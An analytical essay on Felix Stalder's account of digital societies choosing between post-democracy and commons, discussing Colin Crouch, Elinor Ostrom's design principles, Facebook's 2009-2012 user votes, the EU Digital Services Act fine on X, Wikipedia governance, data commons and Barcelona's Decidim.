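# Felix Stalder on post-democracy and the commons as political futures of digital society

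## What choice does Stalder say digital societies face?

Felix Stalder, a professor of digital culture at the Zurich University of the Arts, ends his book *The Digital Condition* (2017; published in German as *Kultur der Digitalität*, 2016) with a political choice. Digital societies can drift into what he calls post-democracy, where everyone may speak but a few decide, or they can build commons, where the people who take part also make the rules. The political scientists Berg, Rakowski and Thiel (2020), in *The Digital Constellation*, count the book among five core texts of the German-language debate on digital society.

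In *Kultur der Digitalität*, Stalder (2016) uses *Digitalität* ("the digital condition" in the translation) to mean the set of relations that people now realise through digital networks when they make, use and change goods of any kind, and when they coordinate what they do. This includes a community garden whose members use an app to share out the watering. His book on culture ends with politics because by "culture" he means the processes in which people work out what matters to them and how they ought to live.

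### How the digital condition came about

The first of the book's three chapters is a history in which the internet appears late. Stalder follows several developments that have roots as far back as the nineteenth century and sped up from the 1960s. More people gained a voice in public life as knowledge work grew, the gay movement fought for recognition and postcolonial thinkers attacked the division of the world into centre and periphery. More areas of life became matters of cultural dispute, a change he traces through the rise of design. People also came to depend on increasingly complex technology for ordinary activities. The scale of the change in work surprised even the economist Fritz Machlup, who measured it. His 1962 study put 43 per cent of American workers in the "knowledge economy", a category he had assembled from schools, government offices, company laboratories and media firms.

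In *Herausforderungen der Digitalität jenseits der Technologie* ("challenges of the digital condition beyond technology"), Stalder argues that the need for information technology came before the technology. By the late 1880s, for example, US officials could no longer finish evaluating one census before the next was due, so they turned to Herman Hollerith's punch cards. A century later the internet spread through societies already under similar strain. About 6 per cent of Germans had access in 1997 and 53 per cent in 2003. Stalder thinks the separate developments combined around then. Each might have been reversible by itself, but he regards the combination as irreversible.

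Far more people now make claims about how to live than the institutions of the print era can handle, and both of Stalder's political paths are responses to this mismatch. In an interview that Beck, Nord and Valentin (2021) printed in *Theologie und Digitalität*, a handbook for theologians, he illustrates the problem with the television news. Editors choose ten to fifteen items for everyone, and in doing so declare everything else less important. From the 1960s, critics asked why the same people always spoke, why so few of the experts were women and why nearly all of them were white. Better editors could have addressed some of these criticisms, but no editor can fit the full range of a diverse society's concerns into fifteen items. In a lecture abstract, Stalder extends the diagnosis from institutions that order knowledge to institutions of representation, which presumably include parliaments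 and parties.

The second chapter describes how people orient themselves when information is filtered after publication instead of before. Stalder names three cultural forms. *Referentiality* is the use of existing cultural material in one's own production. Its smallest form is a "like" or a shared link, by which a user singles out one item and gives it a few seconds of their limited lifetime. *Communality* is the building of shared frames of meaning. Members of a group confirm one another's selections and come to share a view of the world. Such groups are voluntary and formally equal, but hierarchies grow inside them as those who contribute most over time gain attention and authority. *Algorithmicity* is the role of automated procedures in sorting and shaping information before anyone judges it. A Google user chooses among ten results after the software has discarded a vast number of documents,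 using criteria the company sets in secret. Stalder doesn't want to do away with algorithms, because without them, he writes, we would be blind. Any political future he could endorse would therefore include automated sorting, and the dispute is over who controls it.

### Why the politics stays open

Stalder presents the history as irreversible and says the cultural forms follow from it with a certain inevitability, but in the third chapter he argues that people can still influence the politics. In his July 2017 preface to the English edition, he writes that the transformation was too large, scattered and complex for any actor to have steered it. But as the old institutions crumble, he argues, identifiable groups rush in with competing economic and political projects. He considers "There is no alternative" a political claim that serves somebody's agenda, not a finding about how digital societies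 work. The chapter's last part is titled "Against a Lack of Alternatives". In the review *Felix Stalder, Kultur der Digitalität*, Raue (2021) quotes the book's closing sentence, in which the contradictions of the present open up the space of the future.

Two episodes from the book's introduction, in which the same networks and habits served opposite ends, give the argument some support. In May 2014 Conchita Wurst, a bearded drag performer, won the Eurovision Song Contest before 195 million viewers, while fans crocheted beards, painted them on and posted more than 47,000 tweets a minute. At about the same time, opponents of a plan to teach acceptance of sexual diversity in the schools of Baden-Württemberg collected nearly 200,000 signatures, largely through social media, and the state government shelved the plan. Stalder adds that if his analysis is right, the plan will not stay shelved for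 ever. That is a confident forecast for someone who insists that the future is open, and it suggests that he treats social liberalisation as part of the irreversible history, though a reader might well have considered it part of the contested politics.

By the time of the 2017 preface, Stalder thought that authoritarian tendencies and businesses that make money by surveilling their users had gained strength faster than the commons had. He claimed only that the commons still existed as an alternative.

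Stalder also limits his thesis to the cultural development of the transatlantic West. A country where print, broadcasting and parliaments had a different history might face a different choice, or the same one for other reasons.

### What the two paths do to democracy

Stalder (2015) had paired the two terms before the book appeared, in a talk on the politics of data posted under the title "Between Post-Democracy and Commons". A later essay, written for a workshop in Istanbul, explains them most clearly. In it, Stalder (2018) writes that even the most rudimentary definition of democracy contains two elements, public deliberation and binding decision. Deliberation requires a shared and easily accessible space where citizens can express their opinions, compare them and fight over them peacefully. A binding decision, usually made by vote, turns those opinions into a course of action that everyone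 accepts. If deliberation withers, voting becomes a ritual of submission, as in a dictatorship. Stalder uses "post-democracy" for the opposite case, in which people still debate the issues but "experts" or "the market" settle them.

The definition is deliberately thin. A footnote adds the rule of law and the protection of minorities, and mentions education and a degree of social equality as conditions. A constitutional lawyer would naturally object to leaving the first two in a footnote, since a community can debate freely, vote on everything and oppress its minority, yet still meet both parts of the definition. This thinness lends some support to Berg and colleagues, who object to the "rather derivative" understanding of democratic practice in the five books they compare.

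Post-democracy widens deliberation but puts decisions out of people's reach. In the 2016 book, Stalder describes it as a set of strategies that respond to the enormous growth in people's capacity to communicate by separating the chance to take part from the chance to decide. More and more people can, and must, act on their own responsibility, but they have no influence over the conditions under which they do so. He takes Facebook and Google as the clearest cases and calls the system authoritarian at its core.

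A commons usually means a resource, the community that maintains it, and the rules that community makes for it. Stalder uses the word for new institutions in which taking part is directly tied to making decisions. His purest examples are Wikipedia and the free software communities. He sees these institutions as a way for democracy to grow from representation into participation.

Stalder also wants the commons to reunite the economic, social and ethical spheres, which modern societies have largely kept apart. A passage from his book, quoted by Herman (2020) in the review *Felix Stalder, The Digital Condition*, helps to explain what he means by their separation. Economists call the costs and benefits that fall on outsiders to a market deal "externalities", and the parties to the deal need not consider them. In the kind of commons Stalder has in mind, people would have to weigh these effects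 as part of running it. This demands much more than shared decision-making. The members of an online forum could vote on every rule of conduct without addressing who pays for the servers or who earns money from the conversation.

Post-democracy and the commons both involve wide participation, so an observer cannot tell which one a society is heading toward by counting users, posts or comments.

### What Stalder takes from Crouch, and what he adds

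Stalder cites the British sociologist Colin Crouch for the term "post-democracy". In *Post-Democracy* (2004), Crouch argued that the decline of the classes that had once sustained mass politics, together with the rise of global capitalism, had produced a political class more interested in wealthy businesses than in ordinary people. He told Carrigan (2013), in *Five minutes with Colin Crouch*, that he modelled the word on "post-industrial". A post-industrial society still makes and uses industrial goods, but industry is no longer its most dynamic part. A post-democratic society likewise keeps elections and parliaments, but these increasingly become a "formal shell" while small circles of politicians and business leaders do the real work of politics. Crouch was describing a trend, and he never said that Western countries had already become post-democratic.

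In *Postdemokratie revisited*, Crouch illustrates post-democracy with a scene from British election campaigns. On television, a politician speaks among cheering supporters of every age and background, all waving placards that party staff handed out a little earlier. When a camera pulls back, it shows a handful of people in the corner of a large empty warehouse on the edge of town.

In *Post-democracy after the crises*, Crouch (2020) restates two of the causes of post-democracy. Globalisation moved major economic decisions beyond the reach of national democracies, and the old divisions of class and religion, from which people had drawn a political identity, lost their meaning. The European debt crisis seemed to supply perfect examples of post-democracy. The parliaments of Greece and Italy had to choose between voting for prime ministers whom international lenders and leading bankers had designated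 and going without help. They voted for them, which preserved the form of democracy. Crouch warns that this account is too simple, because the democratic credentials of the previous governments were also open to question.

Stalder keeps the core of Crouch's idea, the gap between visible democratic activity and where decisions are actually made. He also keeps the sense that democracy is still declining. But while Crouch's voters are close to puppets and mostly watch, Stalder's citizens are busy all day publishing, rating, sharing and organising. The 2017 preface refers to "requirements" of participation as well as possibilities. The compulsion comes from the forms described in the second chapter, since people exist on a social network only by communicating and become invisible if they stop. This kind of participation can grow for years without making society more democratic, because the post-democratic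 order depends on it.

Crouch has since moved somewhat closer to Stalder's position. He had welcomed the early internet as a help to civic groups, but in 2020 he called that view naive. He now describes wealthy people who buy the technology to target millions of citizens with messages that seem to come from millions of separate people but come from a single source. He objects to the fakery, which investigators could in principle expose. Exposure would change nothing in the situation Stalder describes, because the crowd there is real but has no say.

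Stalder and Crouch also differ over responsibility, which affects how hopeful Stalder can reasonably be. Crouch originally argued that nobody was to blame in the normal sense, because the main causes of post-democracy were beyond easy human control. Stalder describes strategies, which implies that someone is pursuing them and could be made to stop. But if Crouch is right about globalisation, the largest economic decisions would still be made several levels above users who won control of a platform's rules.

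Stalder's definitions can be applied to any system, whether a newspaper, a platform or a city, by asking who can take part and who sets the rules. In the television news of the 1960s, a small number of professionals did both. Nearly everyone can take part in a commercial platform, but its owner sets the rules, while in a commons the participants set them.

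## How can wide participation go with rule by a few?

In *Politics of Data*, a talk he gave in Basel on 4 July 2015, Stalder calls the post-democratic separation of taking part from deciding "decoupling". The English text online is an unedited translation that Felix Gerloff typed as Stalder spoke, so its exact wording isn't very reliable. But Hardt describes the same argument in *Tagungsbericht*, a German report on the conference.

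On Facebook, decoupling works roughly like this. People post, comment, like, join groups and organise events. Facebook records all this activity, and the records are secret or proprietary, so only the company can study what its users do when, say, a privacy setting changes. It can use what it learns to redesign the service. In Stalder's own example, privacy, Facebook's developers build a norm about who sees what into the software, and the people who live by that norm have no direct say in it. The notes of the talk don't say so, but it follows that users can only accept the new design or leave. Leaving is hard because anyone who quits loses the groups and contacts they have there. The activity of those who stay gives the company more data.

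In his 2017 preface, Stalder says he finds the post-democratic tendency in its purest form on commercial platforms because the companies behind them developed within the digital condition and had no older organisation to convert.

Rule by a few can still give users what they want. Stalder mentions in the book's introduction that Facebook increased the number of gender identities available to its users from two to sixty, shortly before Conchita Wurst's victory in 2014. He presents this as a sign of growing cultural variety. It was also a decision by a company, which chose the terms and could have withdrawn them.

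Christiane Heibach, who chaired one of the Basel sessions, suggested that collecting data on this scale leads more or less by itself to a dictatorial or totalitarian system. Stalder disagreed, though the notes omit his reasons. Democratic states have counted and classified whole populations in censuses for generations, which supports his view. But a weaker form of Heibach's worry still holds, because data can outlast the purpose it was collected for. Berg and Hofmann (2021), in *Digital democracy*, describe how governments oblige platforms to open their data to the police and security agencies, and they cite Edward Snowden's disclosures about how closely intelligence services worked with companies. A later, less scrupulous government could use data that a firm gathered to sell advertising.

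### How a small centre manages a huge crowd

In the Basel talk, Stalder traces the power of the few to their control of data, but he doesn't explain how they can manage so many people. He goes further in *Data Colonialism and Data Commons* (2020), the revised text of a talk he gave in New Delhi. There he asks whether information technology might be a conservative force, one that strengthens people who are already powerful. He writes that he finds this hard to ask because he remembers the 1990s, when everything seemed possible. He now thinks the technology has preserved central managers' ability to organise distant processes, extract value from them and ignore the costs that fall on outsiders. He describes five changes through which it did this.

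The simplest reason is scale. Digital infrastructure is extremely expensive to build, but each additional user costs almost nothing, which favours the largest operators. Software also lets them reach the whole world while adjusting the service to each person.

Inflexibility is no longer a weakness of large organisations. Clerks could reorganise paper files only with great effort, but a company can recombine database records whenever its needs change. Stalder says, without giving figures, that strikes at Amazon warehouses in Italy and Germany had no discernible effect on the efficiency of the company's logistics, because such a flexible organisation can work around a local obstacle.

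Speed makes it hard for anyone without access to the infrastructure to understand what is happening, and leaves little time to reflect or organise. Quantification determines what managers notice. Anything that nobody measures becomes an externality they can ignore.

Finally, protocols replace norms. People can argue about a norm, interpret it or break it, but a protocol fixes in advance what they can do. Stalder dates this change to the 1970s, when privatisation gave market procedures precedence over law and democratic debate. On social media, he argues, technical and social protocols now operate regardless of the difference between fact and fiction.

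Scale and flexibility help explain how a few people can manage so many, and speed and protocols help explain why the many find it hard to object. But Wikipedia, which Stalder counts as a commons, also serves a worldwide public from databases and relies on software protocols. So the five changes can't produce rule by a few on their own, and it also matters who owns the system.

Stalder calls the combination of these changes with private or state control "data colonialism", meaning that someone extracts data from people and rules them through it without their consent. His example of foreign rule is Facebook's free internet service, which gave access only to platforms the company chose and which India rejected in 2016. He is more interested in domestic cases, where a country's own elites apply the same principles, often with the help of the global companies. Replacing a foreign platform with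 a national one then solves little, since the new owner may extract just as much data and pass it to the government. The word "colonialism" is open to challenge because Facebook's users accept its terms, which colonised peoples never had the chance to do. Stalder's charge therefore depends on how real the users' alternatives are.

For Stalder, power comes mainly from aggregating and analysing data, and less from collecting it. A taxi driver, for example, knows the time, route and price of every trip she makes. A platform that holds the same facts about every driver in the city can work out where demand will rise and what passengers will pay, and set prices accordingly. Even a complete copy of her own records would help her very little against the platform. The imbalance is hard to see because each item may be trivial and already known to the person it describes, while the advantage comes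 from comparisons that only the owner of the data can make.

Stalder thinks this form of knowledge undermines democracy, which in his view assumes that people can understand the world well enough to form an opinion and that their own judgement counts. What he calls data behaviourism drops the second assumption. It ignores thoughts and opinions and counts only behaviour that a third party can measure, and that third party then claims to know people better than they know themselves. By this logic, an election campaign only needs to get people to put their mark in the right place, and any trick is permissible because their reasons don't matter.

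Parties tried to manipulate voters long before databases existed, and Stalder offers no measure of how much better they have become at it. His argument is stronger where measurement replaces voting. Berg and Hofmann describe proposals for "data democracy", in which officials would use data to build a picture of citizens and design better policies. Critics object that such schemes substitute data collection for political participation. A government could use them to learn exactly what people want without letting them decide anything.

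Stalder also argues, in the book's introduction, that platforms get users into the habit of acting under conditions they can't influence, and that this habit helps to explain why so many areas of society accept post-democracy. He calls that acceptance "otherwise inexplicable", which goes too far, because Crouch had offered an explanation in 2004, the year Facebook started. Platforms may well have added to the acceptance, but to find out, somebody would have to compare heavy users with similar people who stay off social media, and ask how much each group minds having no say at work or in their town.

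### When Facebook let its users vote

Herman complains in her review that Stalder's discussion of the dominance of internet companies adds little new information to support his argument. One of his examples is email, which lets people write to one another as equals while Google, as the owner of Gmail, keeps its power. This example is weak because email runs on open standards, and a person who leaves Gmail can still write to everyone they know. Herman's complaint also applies to the Basel talk and the 2020 essay, in which Stalder illustrates his mechanism more than he tests it.

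Facebook let users vote on its policies between 2009 and 2012, which is a better test of Stalder's argument. He doesn't mention the votes in the talk or the essay, so this application of his argument is the report's own.

The scheme began with a protest. As Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos recount in *A Democracy called Facebook?*, Facebook changed its terms in February 2009 so that it could keep using people's information for advertising after they had left. Users and privacy groups objected, and the company backed down, so users could evidently do more than accept the rules or leave. Some had organised on Facebook itself. Julius Harper, who helped run a group against the new terms, later helped administer the official group for discussing their replacement.

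On 26 February, Facebook (2009) promised its users "an unprecedented role" in determining its future policies. The company would publish each proposed change for comment. If more than 7,000 people commented, users would vote, but the result would bind Facebook only if more than 30 per cent of active users took part. Users could not comment or vote on the timing and rollout of products under this process. They could therefore vote on a document about privacy, but Facebook alone decided when to launch a feature that changed what their friends saw.

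Engelmann and colleagues count twelve proposals and three votes. The table adds turnout figures for 2009 from ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*, for June 2012 from Benton's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*, and for December 2012 from *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012) by Elliot Schrage, then Facebook's vice president in charge of public policy.

| Vote | People voting | Share of active users | Result | What Facebook did |
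|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | more than 600,000 | about 0.3% | 74.3% for the new documents | adopted them |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | about 0.04% | 86.9% against the changes | adopted them |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | about 0.06% | 88% against the changes, which included an end to voting | adopted them |

Facebook carried out its proposals after every vote, whether or not the voters agreed. This broke no promise, because the result in December 2012 needed more than 300 million votes to be binding.

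In Facebook's defence, the low turnout may mean that most people didn't want to govern the site, in which case nobody had to take the decision away from them. Schrage says that Facebook publicised the last vote by email and in news feeds, and the press covered it widely, yet well over 99 per cent of users stayed away. It's hard to argue that 0.06 per cent of a population should bind the rest.

Engelmann and colleagues, however, analysed 5,269 user comments from around the final vote and found that lack of notice was a common complaint. One person had found the notification in a little-used message folder after voting had closed. People who comment on a policy page are hardly typical users, and their complaints can't show how many others missed the vote. The turnout threshold is stronger evidence. Turnout in 2009 fell short of it by a factor of about a hundred, and ABC News reported that Facebook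 would consider lowering it. Three years later, Schrage wrote in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* that the company had not changed the process since 2009.

In *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, Schrage (2012) justified ending voting by arguing that the 7,000-comment trigger rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. His argument had some merit, since Engelmann and colleagues found many ready-made texts among the comments, including declarations that people posted because they believed this would stop Facebook from using their data commercially. This flaw was a reason to change the trigger, but Facebook instead abolished the vote and kept the comments.

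The comments had some effect. According to Schrage, by June 2012 the company had processed more than 150,000 of them and made dozens of substantive changes in response. Stalder's picture of users without any influence over their conditions is therefore too bleak, though users had no way to stop a proposal that Facebook had settled on. The votes fit his account of behaviourism well, because an advisory ballot only gives more information to the people who decide. Facebook could treat the 589,141 votes against its proposal much as it treats likes, as a sign of what users feel, and weigh them against its own plans.

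The episode fits Stalder's emphasis on secret data less well. Facebook published its drafts, and an outside auditor checked the count. Secrecy may make rule by a few easier, but Facebook prevailed because it owned the service and had written the rules of the vote. It would have prevailed even if every user had seen all its data.

### What elected governments can still do

In the June 2012 announcement, Schrage gave another reason for Facebook to review the votes, arguing that regulators now provided "a new layer of accountability". The company had agreed to regular privacy audits in a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, the Irish data protection authority had examined its practices, and as a listed company it answered to the US securities regulator. His argument is also an objection to Stalder, because if elected governments can bind a platform, its users still have some say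 over it as citizens.

The European Union has since gone much further with its Digital Services Act, which sets duties for online platforms and lets the European Commission fine the largest ones. On 5 December 2025 the Commission announced its first decision that a platform had broken the Act, and fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million. It found three violations. X sold its blue "verified" checkmark to anyone who paid, without meaningfully checking their identity, which could deceive other users. Its public archive of advertisements lacked essential information, such as who had paid for them. X also unjustifiably obstructed researchers who wanted to study its public data. The Commission gave the company 60 working days to say how it would deal with the checkmark and 90 working days to submit a plan for the other two problems.

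Under the decision, users could expect a less misleading badge and a better chance that independent researchers would discover what happens on the platform. The demand for researcher access directly addresses the secrecy in Stalder's mechanism. But users received no share of the fine and no vote on X's rules. X was to propose remedies for the Commission to judge.

Other parts of the Act give users the right to contest the removal of a post and, on the largest platforms, to choose a feed that doesn't rely on profiling them. These protections are worthwhile for individuals, but they don't let users as a group decide how the standard feed should work.

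Governments are also awkward allies against the platforms. Berg and Hofmann point out that states that regulate platforms also want their data and use them to enforce the law, so the interests of states and platforms can align. They add that government claims to "digital sovereignty" against the platforms mostly strengthen the nation state and do little for democratisation.

Even so, the Act weakens any claim that platform rules have moved beyond democratic control. Europeans elect the parliament that helped to pass it, and a low turnout among X's users doesn't release the company from its duties. Citizens can influence binding decisions, though slowly and indirectly, and X's owner remains free to set rules on anything the law doesn't cover.

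## How would a commons govern itself and its data?

A commons puts participants in the place of a platform's owner, whereas regulation limits what the owner may do. In *Digital commons*, Dulong de Rosnay and Stalder (2020) argue that shared management makes a resource a commons. A sea that anyone may fish without limit is not a commons, because nobody manages it. A lighthouse that the state runs for every passing ship is not one either, because the sailors have no part in managing it. A commons decays without "commoning", the continuing work of sharing and governing.

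The theory comes largely from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2009. In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a resource will ruin it unless someone imposes a solution from outside. Ostrom studied fishers, farmers and herders who had found their own solutions.

### What long-lived commons share

In a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Ostrom describes looking for specific rules that set the surviving commons apart from the failures. After weeks of reading cases and redoing the statistics, she had found none. She then looked for more general regularities and found a pattern, which she published in 1990 as eight "design principles". The principles on boundaries, rule-making, monitoring and sanctions matter most for Stalder's argument.

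Long-lived commons have clear boundaries, so members know who may use the resource and where it ends. A fisher who limits his own catch wants to be sure strangers won't take the rest. Drawing the boundaries on a map isn't enough if people don't know about them. In one farming community next to Guatemala's Maya Biosphere Reserve, almost 80 per cent of the farmers knew nothing about the reserve.

Most people affected by the rules can also help change them. Ostrom thinks this makes the rules fairer. It is also practical, since distant officials may not notice that local conditions have changed.

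The people who monitor the resource are users themselves or answer to the users. A study of 130 forests in a dozen countries found that local people with a recognised right to harvest were more likely to monitor one another, and that the forests were in better condition where they did.

Sanctions start small and grow with the seriousness of the offence. This puzzled Ostrom, who had spent 15 years studying the police and knew the economists' argument that a penalty must outweigh the gain from breaking the law. She came to see the first penalty mainly as a way of informing the offender that the neighbours have noticed, would catch others too, and still trust him.

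Michael Cox classified 33 papers that had tested the principles. Of these, 24 supported them moderately or strongly, 4 were neutral and 5 were negative. But the papers dealt with forests, pastures, irrigation and fisheries, so they can't show that the principles also work for software or data.

Dulong de Rosnay and Stalder argue that digital commons, such as an online encyclopedia, differ fundamentally from physical ones, such as a fishery, because use does not deplete them. Digital commons suffer instead from too few contributions and from "pollution", such as vandalism or false statements. They can therefore draw their boundaries loosely and count everyone who accepts the licence as part of the community. Membership alone gives people rather little influence. A person who downloads free software and never speaks to its developers has no more influence on their plans than a Facebook user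 has on Facebook's, although she may copy the program and change it herself.

### How Wikipedia makes and enforces a rule

Wikipedia, one of Stalder's purest examples, has its own versions of Ostrom's principles. The English-language edition, for instance, bans "edit wars", in which people keep undoing one another's changes. Editors generally may not undo other people's work on the same page more than three times in 24 hours.

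An editor who wants to change such a rule posts a proposal on a public discussion page, where others can support it, oppose it or suggest different wording. Major discussions often run for about a month. Someone who took no part then judges whether the participants have reached a consensus, giving more weight to good reasons than to the number of people on each side. If they have, an editor adds the new wording to the policy page, and if not, the old rule stands.

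Any editor can report a breach. Administrators are volunteers whom the other editors have trusted with extra powers. They can warn offenders or block them for a short time, and they usually impose longer blocks for repeated offences. A blocked editor can appeal.

In *Digitale Solidarität* ("digital solidarity"), an essay first published in English in 2013, Stalder blames many of Wikipedia's problems on the lack of a system for resolving conflicts. Often, he writes, the side with more stamina wins, or someone loses access in a way that looks arbitrary from outside. He is wrong that there was no system, since the English edition has had an Arbitration Committee for its hardest disputes since 2004. His point about stamina is stronger, because a month-long argument favours people with a lot of spare time, and others may settle it before an editor with a job and small children can catch up.

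Participants can check most of this. Each article's history shows its earlier versions, with the time of every change and the account that made it. Old discussions stay in public archives, and a log shows which administrator blocked whom, and why. An editor who suspects an administrator of favouring friends can go through that person's decisions. Some material is not public, including deleted pages and part of the Arbitration Committee's correspondence. Even so, a Facebook user who suspected a moderator of the same thing would have far less to examine.

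The preference for consensus is somewhat at odds with Stalder's definition of democracy, which requires a binding decision, usually by vote. He explains in *Digitale Solidarität* that online projects avoid votes because they depend on voluntary work and an outvoted minority might leave, which in extreme cases splits the project.

The volunteers don't decide everything, either. A community of editors isn't a legal entity, so it can't sign a contract or employ anyone. According to Dulong de Rosnay and Stalder, most large digital commons therefore combine a community with a foundation, whose paid staff take over some of the work. The Wikimedia Foundation, for example, runs Wikipedia's servers.

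### Who should own a city's bike-share data?

Wikipedia's editors want as many readers as possible, but people may have good reasons to restrict access to data about their lives. Stalder addresses this problem in the half of his 2020 essay on data colonialism that proposes alternatives. He writes that whoever collects data currently owns them, and that privacy law sets only weak limits. He wants the people who produce the data to own them instead.

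Individual rights can't achieve this, in his view, because most data are relational: they record what happens between people or between people and things. Suppose a city has a bike-share scheme with 200 stations and 10,000 riders. One rider takes the last bicycle from the hospital at 8.05 and leaves it at the railway station at 8.21. The record concerns both her and the nurse who finds no bicycle at 8.10, and it has little value until someone combines it with the other riders' records.

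If the company that runs the scheme owns the data, it can see where bicycles run out and send more. It can also raise prices where riders have no other way to get to work, or sell its findings to a property developer. A rider might use her privacy rights to get a copy of her record or have it deleted, but deleting one person's record out of 10,000 barely changes the overall pattern.

The city could instead make the company publish the trips, without names, as open data. A student could then map the neighbourhoods with too few bicycles, and a newspaper could check the company's claims about its service. But a global taxi platform could download the same file, combine it with its own data and raise fares wherever the bicycles were about to run out. Stalder objects to open data because platforms can still keep private the analysis that gives them their power.

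In a data commons, an association of riders or residents would own the data. It might let city planners use the data for free, forbid anyone to set individual prices, and charge a navigation company for access. Dulong de Rosnay and Stalder also mention that a city could require companies supplying it with transport apps to release them as free software. Stalder expects that communities will often have to keep data local and restrict their use. He therefore opposes the World Trade Organization's plans for a "free flow of data", which he considers free extraction.

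Ostrom's chapter for Ingram and Hong helps clarify what "own" would mean here. It divides property into five rights: to enter, to harvest, to manage, to exclude others, and to sell or lease any of these. The users of many long-lived commons never had the right to sell. The association could likewise control its data without having the right to sell them. Charging for access would be a kind of lease, though, so the members would have to set limits on it.

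One reason to keep those limits tight is that a commons that values data mainly for their price may reproduce the trade it was supposed to replace, as van Maanen, Ducuing and Fia (2024) warn in *Data commons*. For example, an association that pays its staff from the navigation company's fees will find it hard to refuse that company's next request.

The association also has to decide who belongs to it. Van Maanen and colleagues give no single answer, because they consider the boundaries of a data commons contentious.

 

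They distinguish "thin" communities, whose members cooperate to solve a shared problem, from "thick" ones, whose members also share a language, beliefs and a long history, as in indigenous movements for control over data. People who have only a bike-share subscription in common form a thin community, and many of them may never come to a meeting.

Any boundary would also leave someone out. Tourists produce trip data but soon go home, and people on the outskirts produce none because they have no station nearby. If only riders can vote, they may well put the next stations where riders already live. If all residents can vote, people who produced none of the data will help control it, which departs from Stalder's principle that the producers should own the data.

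Graduated sanctions would be less effective here than in a fishery. A fisher who breaks the rules takes one day's catch, and a small fine may be enough to stop him from doing it again. But a company that copies the whole trip file already has what it wanted, and a later ban won't recover the copy. The association could reduce this risk by running outsiders' analyses on its own servers and releasing only the results.

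Stalder calls the privacy perspective "highly problematic" because it ties data to individuals, but riders would still need individual rights against their own association. The record of a regular trip at five in the morning can reveal where someone lives and works, even without a name, and a majority shouldn't be able to vote to publish it. Stalder is more careful in a later article with Dulong de Rosnay, where they write that a commons of personal data would govern how others reuse the data and would not share personal information.

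### What Barcelona tried

A commons needs money for servers, analysts and meetings. In *Digitale Solidarität*, Stalder adds two principles to Ostrom's list: a community needs adequate resources, and its members need enough shared culture to trust one another and agree on what the problem is. He calls it cynical to demand self-organisation from communities that lack the means, referring to Britain's "big society" policy. He therefore wants commons to engage with the state, and criticises activists who have no strategy for doing so.

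Barcelona was his main example of such engagement. In the 2017 preface, Stalder praises a network of "rebel cities", led by Barcelona and Madrid, where community-based movements had won the highest offices. The most important concept he takes from them is "technological sovereignty", the idea that the people who use and are affected by a technical infrastructure should control it.

Dulong de Rosnay and Stalder report that Barcelona began introducing a participation platform called Decidim (Catalan for "we decide") in 2017. They also mention two EU-funded projects, D-CENT and DECODE, which developed tools for online participation and for citizens' control of data. A *Data Commons Manifesto* followed in 2019. Dulong de Rosnay and Stalder don't say how many residents used Decidim or how often the council carried out their proposals. Without both figures, it is hard to tell whether the council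 used the platform to share power or only to collect opinions, as Facebook did with its votes.

The movement lost the mayor's office in 2023. Decidim is free software, so a new council can't take the code away from its users. However, the council can stop putting important questions to residents, or ignore their answers. Another of Ostrom's principles is that governments must at least recognise users' right to organise, and a commons that also gets its money and authority from city hall depends even more on that recognition. But a city election gives a say to residents who have never used Decidim, so a council that changes course after one isn't necessarily acting undemocratically.

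### Do the first members take over?

A few people can also gain control of commons that are independent of city government. In the early twentieth century, the sociologist Robert Michels proposed an "iron law of oligarchy". He argued that as membership organisations grow, a small group of early members gains a monopoly on power, and its interests gradually diverge from those of the other members.

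Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, tested this on 683 of the largest wikis hosted by Wikia, a company that applied Wikipedia's model to other subjects. They analysed every edit from Wikia's founding in 2004 to April 2010 to see what administrators did as their wikis grew.

When a wiki's number of registered contributors grew by a factor of about 2.7, its odds of adding an administrator fell by about a fifth. A 1 per cent rise in accounts went with a 3 per cent rise in administrative work by administrators, after adjusting for the total amount of such work. The same rise went with a 5 per cent increase in the number of edits by experienced contributors that administrators undid, after adjusting for how much those contributors edited.

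Each result has a more innocent explanation. A large wiki may already have enough administrators, and undoing an edit may simply correct a mistake. Together, though, the results fit Michels's law well. Shaw and Hill add that some wikis looked more democratic than others, but leave the reasons to future research. Their sample didn't include Wikipedia. *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (2022) treats it as an open question whether open-source software projects follow the same pattern.

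Stalder accepts that commons have hierarchies. In *Digitale Solidarität* he defends them, arguing that digital commons depend on their most active contributors, who are more likely to stay if they can shape the project. He and Dulong de Rosnay argue that even a founder called a "benevolent dictator" has limited power, because the contributors are volunteers and nobody has exclusive control of the resource.

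The defence from merit doesn't fit Shaw and Hill's last result, because administrators increasingly undid the work of experienced contributors. The freedom to leave is a better defence. Dissatisfied editors can take a copy of the articles with them, while Facebook's users can't take their network. But these editors can't take the readers or the other editors, so they still give up a lot by leaving.

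One strength of wikis is their open records, which let Shaw and Hill measure the concentration of power. Members who want to challenge their administrators can use the same kind of evidence.

### Copyright, public service media and voting

Raue, a lawyer, asks in his review whether copyright might help stop centralised platforms from widening the gap in power and income, and leaves the question open. Stalder says in the book's introduction that none of the developments he describes needs or justifies copyright in its present form, and he refers readers to a separate book for his reasons.

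Stalder's own examples give Raue some support. Free software often uses "copyleft" licences, which let anyone change and share a program on condition that they pass on the same freedoms. Programmers can enforce this condition because copyright lets them decide how others may use their work. Copyright would give the bike-share association much less control, since it generally doesn't protect bare facts such as the time and place of a trip.

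Fuchs (2021), in *The Digital Commons and the Digital Public Sphere*, challenges the two-way choice more directly. He wants a third kind of platform alongside commercial and community-run ones, a public service platform that a broadcaster like the BBC could operate. The state would guarantee its funding and remit, but an independent board would govern it. In his example, a television channel broadcasts a live debate with no time limit and shows some of the videos that viewers make and upload to a public alternative to YouTube.

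In Stalder's terms, such a platform wouldn't be a commons, because its users wouldn't write the rules. It wouldn't be post-democratic either, because they could hold the board to account through laws and elected representatives. Fuchs warns that governments may capture a public platform by choosing its board, while community platforms tend to stay small and rely on unpaid or badly paid work, or else turn into ordinary businesses. Public funding could help a service reach millions of people who don't want to run it.

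Dulong de Rosnay and Stalder allow for this, since they accept that not every resource can or should be a commons. They present commons as a third way besides market and state, but Stalder's book ends with a choice between only two options, and neither is a well-run public service.

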